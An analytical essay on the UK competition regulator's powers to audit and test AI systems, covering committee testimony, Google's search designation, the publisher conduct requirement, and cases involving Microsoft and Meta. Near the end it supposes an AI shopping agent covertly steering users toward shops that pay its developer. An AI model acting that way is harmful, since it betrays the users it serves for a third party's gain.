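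In the October 2023 letter, Hayter was confident that the law covered what firms do, but much less confident that the CMA could find out what they were doing.

### From investigation to rule

An SMS investigation starts with a public notice that names the firm and the digital activity. The CMA invites comments, gathers evidence, publishes a proposed decision for consultation, and must reach a final decision within nine months. To control how a designated firm treats its customers or competitors, the CMA must write separate conduct requirements. It must explain what each one is for, why it would work and why the burden on the firm is proportionate. Each must also promote fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency, and belong to one of the types the Act permits. The CMA consults again before imposing a requirement, then must keep it under review and can change or withdraw it.

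The EU's Digital Markets Act sets out in advance the obligations and prohibitions that apply equally to every firm the European Commission designates as a "gatekeeper". By January 2025 there were seven gatekeepers, with 24 designated services. Hayter told the Communications and Digital Committee that the CMA would instead fit its rules to each firm, though he would not say which approach was better while the two regimes were at such different stages.

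Baroness Wheatcroft thought the British approach amounted to "asking nicely", and that large technology companies had already used every trick to avoid complying fully in the EU. Hayter replied that firms that refused to engage could face substantial fines. He also expected tailored rules to spare British consumers some of the product delays seen in the EU. Apple had blamed regulatory uncertainty for its cautious release of Apple Intelligence there, pointing to a broad EU rule on making its products work with those of other companies. Hayter could not imagine the CMA imposing a rule like that without long discussions with the firm first. But the CMA has to hold these discussions for every rule, which takes time.

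### The test the CMA could not order

Hayter wrote in the letter that it was "critical" for the CMA to be able to examine AI systems as they operate in practice. The CMA had no power to make a business put chosen prompts into its AI system and hand over the outputs.

This might have mattered in a case the letter mentions, in which the CMA was investigating Amazon and Google under consumer law over fake reviews. The CMA wanted to know whether the companies' AI detection systems were robust against people trying to get round them. An obvious test would be to run known fakes through each detector and count how many it missed. The CMA could ask the companies for information about their detectors, but on Hayter's account it could not order them to run that test.

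Officials can test a public chatbot by typing questions into it, but they can't do this with a system that works behind the scenes, such as one that ranks products or sets personal discounts. Hayter noted that access was especially hard to get when a firm had built the connection to its system only for its own use. Firms' descriptions of their training data could also have too little detail to be useful.

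The Bill would let the CMA observe and test the systems of firms with strategic market status (SMS), but would not give it the same power in ordinary competition and consumer cases, which can involve any firm. Even for SMS firms, Hayter expected the CMA mostly to review the firm's own plans for checking its language models rather than audit the models itself.

### Three accounts in six weeks

Hayter sent the letter on 9 October. At the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 25 October, Dawn Butler asked him whether the Bill gave the CMA enough powers, and he said it was "in good shape". When she asked what he would add, he praised the Bill again, then said, "if you're really pushing me", that its competition and consumer parts lacked the power to investigate algorithms. He gave this as an example of "specific points of detail".

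Greg Clark asked whether the CMA had checked the Bill for gaps in relation to AI. "Yes, in effect," Hayter said. Clark kept asking whether there were other gaps, and Hayter said he did not think so, but would not claim perfect foresight. Clark complained of "a kind of sluggishness", given that the Bill was still before Parliament and could be changed. Hayter had already described the gap in a letter, but it was not yet public, so Clark probably did not know about it.

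Fletcher, who gave evidence in Hayter's place on 21 November, told the Communications and Digital Committee that the CMA's powers allowed it to look at the whole supply chain, from developers to consumers. Baroness Stowell said this seemed inconsistent with the letter, because Fletcher had made it sound "like the CMA was on top of it all". Fletcher accepted that there were "some limitations", but said that so far the CMA had the tools it needed to understand the models.

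The three accounts are compatible. Fletcher was mainly describing which firms and conduct the law covers, while the passage that worried Baroness Stowell was about the evidence the CMA can obtain. Hayter's praise was largely for the digital markets part of the Bill, which did include the testing power. The letter is also more optimistic in places than Baroness Stowell suggested. A few pages before describing the gap, Hayter wrote that the CMA would be "well-equipped" to carry out technical audits where needed.

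It is harder to explain why the CMA told peers that this ability was critical when, sixteen days later, Hayter presented its absence from most of the CMA's work to MPs as a detail. Fletcher's words "to date" also matter, because the CMA had not audited any language models, so it had had little chance to find its tools inadequate.

Hayter may have had a tactical reason to play down the gap in the CMA's powers. He told Clark that the Bill would put the CMA in a very good position if Parliament passed it as introduced, and publicly asking for more powers might have encouraged others to seek changes to it. This is a guess about his motive, but it fits his answers better than sluggishness does. Clark was still right that there would be no easier time to ask for more powers.

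### Staff and audits

The CMA had no staff dedicated to AI governance in October 2023, according to Hayter. It moved people between projects, and 15 to 20 of them had worked on the foundation models review, equivalent to about ten full-time staff for four months. It employed nine data scientists and had funding for five more. Three data engineers and 20 technologists supported them.

The CMA had audited no LLMs in the previous five years. The committee had asked about three kinds of audit: governance audits, which examine a firm's policies and procedures; empirical audits, which examine a system's inputs and outputs; and technical audits, which examine the code and data. The CMA had completed about ten investigations of other large systems that Hayter considered comparable to governance or empirical audits. A minority were internal exercises that led to no formal action.

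Dame Melanie Dawes told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that about 50 of Ofcom's roughly 1,350 staff worked in data science and machine learning. Ofcom's figure covers more kinds of specialist than the CMA's nine, which rises to 32 if engineers and technologists are included. Some regulators were in a much weaker position. Anna Boaden of the Equality and Human Rights Commission told the Communications and Digital Committee that the commission's budget had fallen by about 30% in real terms over ten years, and that it could not easily afford to go to court over AI.

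In January 2025 Hayter told the Communications and Digital Committee that the CMA's specialist data and technology group numbered about 100. That included business and financial analysts, so the number of technical staff had not necessarily tripled. Pay was still a problem. The committee had asked the Treasury to exempt the CMA from civil service pay limits, as Ofcom and the Financial Conduct Authority are, but Cardell said this had not happened. She expected other employers to see people who worked on the first year of the new regime as "gold dust".

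In its final report on language models, in February 2024, the Lords committee concluded that relying on existing regulators would work only if they had proper resources and powers. It wanted the Government to give the main regulators a standard set of powers to obtain information about AI and carry out all three kinds of audit, backed by meaningful sanctions. Those powers would have closed the gap Hayter described. That month the Government announced £10 million to improve regulators' AI skills, and asked them to publish their plans for AI by the end of April. The money might help with hiring and training, but it would not give the CMA the power to order a test.

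The Act that Parliament passed in May 2024 appears to have left the gap open. Its part on digital markets lets the CMA make a firm carry out a test or demonstration, but its parts on competition and consumer law have no clear equivalent.

### Publishers' content and AI search

Google's search engine relies on a crawler, a program that reads web pages so that the search engine can list them. Google also uses these pages to train generative AI models and to "ground" their answers, meaning that the system looks up relevant pages when someone asks a question and bases its answer on them. Many publishers cannot realistically withdraw from Google's search results, because they depend on the visitors those results bring.

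Answering Lord Hall in January 2025, Hayter told the Communications and Digital Committee that publishers were worried about possible links between search indexing and the collection of data for AI. He thought both the CMA and Ofcom might examine crawlers, and that the CMA would want to consider AI-powered search if it investigated the search market. He warned that action on competition was unlikely to solve all the news industry's problems.

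A week later, on 14 January, the CMA opened an investigation into Google's search services. The CMA's case page, *Google's general search and search advertising services*, lists Hayter among the five decision makers, so he was helping to apply the law he had recommended to Parliament. The CMA designated Google on 10 October 2025, three days before the legal deadline.

The designation covers Google's AI-written search summaries, called AI Overviews, and its more conversational form of search, called AI Mode. The CMA left out Google's separate chatbot, the Gemini assistant, but said it would keep this under review because it was uncertain how the market would develop.

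On 3 June 2026 the CMA imposed a conduct requirement on Google about publishers' content. *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA's decision, requires Google to let publishers keep content it collected for search out of its generative AI. A newspaper could, for instance, let AI Overviews use its news reports but not its restaurant reviews. Google must also explain how it uses the collected content, give publishers figures on how people engage with it in AI search features, and take reasonable steps to credit it accurately.

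This rule lets publishers keep pages collected for Google's search engine out of Gemini. Gemini is outside the designation, but the CMA can regulate what Google does with those pages. This does not give the CMA a general power to set rules for Gemini.

Google objected to several parts of the proposal, arguing that controls for individual pages would require constant re-crawling, and that a separate choice about training outside search would let publishers take the traffic from AI answers while refusing to help build the models. The CMA kept the page-level controls because it had seen no evidence that they would need more crawling, but it did not require separate controls for training and grounding. It also extended the rule to fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular job. Publishers had warned that Google could otherwise use their pages for fine-tuning instead.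 Google must not rank a publisher lower in search results for opting out.

Publishers did not get everything they wanted either. Many asked for Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they would not have to trust Google to respect their choices, but the CMA chose controls within Google's existing system. Google may still use content that appears in open datasets, even if the publisher has opted out. The CMA set no terms for payment and said it would bring forward further measures if needed. Some publishers doubted they could risk opting out, given how prominent AI Overviews had become. The rule gives publishers a new choice, but how much it helps them in negotiations depends on whether enough of them can use it.

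The CMA also decided against requiring an independent audit at the outset. Google must submit an implementation plan and report on its own compliance every six months in the first year. This is close to Hayter's 2023 prediction that the CMA would rely mainly on firms' own checks. The CMA can still gather evidence with its formal powers or commission an expert report if it has doubts.

### How quickly the regime has worked

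In January 2025 Hayter told the Communications and Digital Committee that the CMA aimed to consider its first conduct requirements alongside the designation investigation. Cardell hoped to impose an initial set as soon as the designation was made. The nine-month limit that Baroness Wheatcroft had questioned covered only the designation investigation, and the publisher requirement came nearly eight months after designation. Most of the requirement's provisions were due to take effect on 3 December 2026, almost 23 months after the investigation opened, and Google has until March 2027 to introduce the page-level controls.

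After the consultation opened in January 2026, but before the final rule, Google announced that it was developing a way for publishers to opt out of AI features in search. In May it also announced plans to build AI agents, which carry out tasks for users, further into search. The CMA has said it will monitor whether such changes to search make the rule less effective.

### Rules for some AI companies

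Google complained that the proposed rule could place it "under heavier restrictions than its close AI rivals". The International Center for Law and Economics, a research organisation, warned the CMA of a two-tier system in which other AI developers would have to follow only ordinary copyright law. The CMA replied that its rule dealt with problems arising from Google's position in search, and that the government's work on AI and copyright was separate.

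The CMA's answer is sound on competition, because a publisher can block another company's crawler without losing its place in Google's results. But if a publisher's complaint is that AI companies use its work without paying, the answer helps only with Google. Hayter had confined his claim to market power, so it did not cover that broader complaint.

Two further decisions may test the claim. In September 2026 the CMA (2026) revised its proposals for the screens where Android phone and Chrome browser users choose a search provider. Telecompaper's *UK wants Google to add AI assistants to Android, Chrome search choice* reports that the options would include AI assistants, because people increasingly use services such as ChatGPT instead of search engines. The CMA was still analysing responses in late October.

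In October the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft in business software. *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal* (Ingham, 2026) reported that the CMA was looking at bundling and at rivals to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. This is the kind of leveraging the CMA had worried about in its work on foundation models. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026) gives 13 February 2027 as the deadline for a final decision.

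All these cases concern powerful firms in older markets, such as search or office software, that have moved into AI. They support Hayter's claim that the Act can deal with AI in other markets, but they do not test his claim about AI markets themselves, because none concerns the supply of foundation models. It is also unclear how soon the CMA could act in those markets. It would have to show that a developer's market power was entrenched, which is difficult while the ranking of the leading models keeps changing. If it waits until one developer clearly has a lasting lead, it will have missed the chance to act early, as Hayter wanted it to.

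Consumer law has no such threshold. When Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent, in the UK in November 2026, the CMA (2026) said that the same consumer protection rules applied to it as to any other product. Hayter had relied on the same reasoning in 2023, but he also identified a gap in the CMA's consumer powers. If an agent steered its users towards shops that paid its developer, consumer law would apply. Officials could try the agent themselves, but if that gap remains open, they could not use their consumer powers to make the developer run thousands of requests of their choosing and hand over the results.
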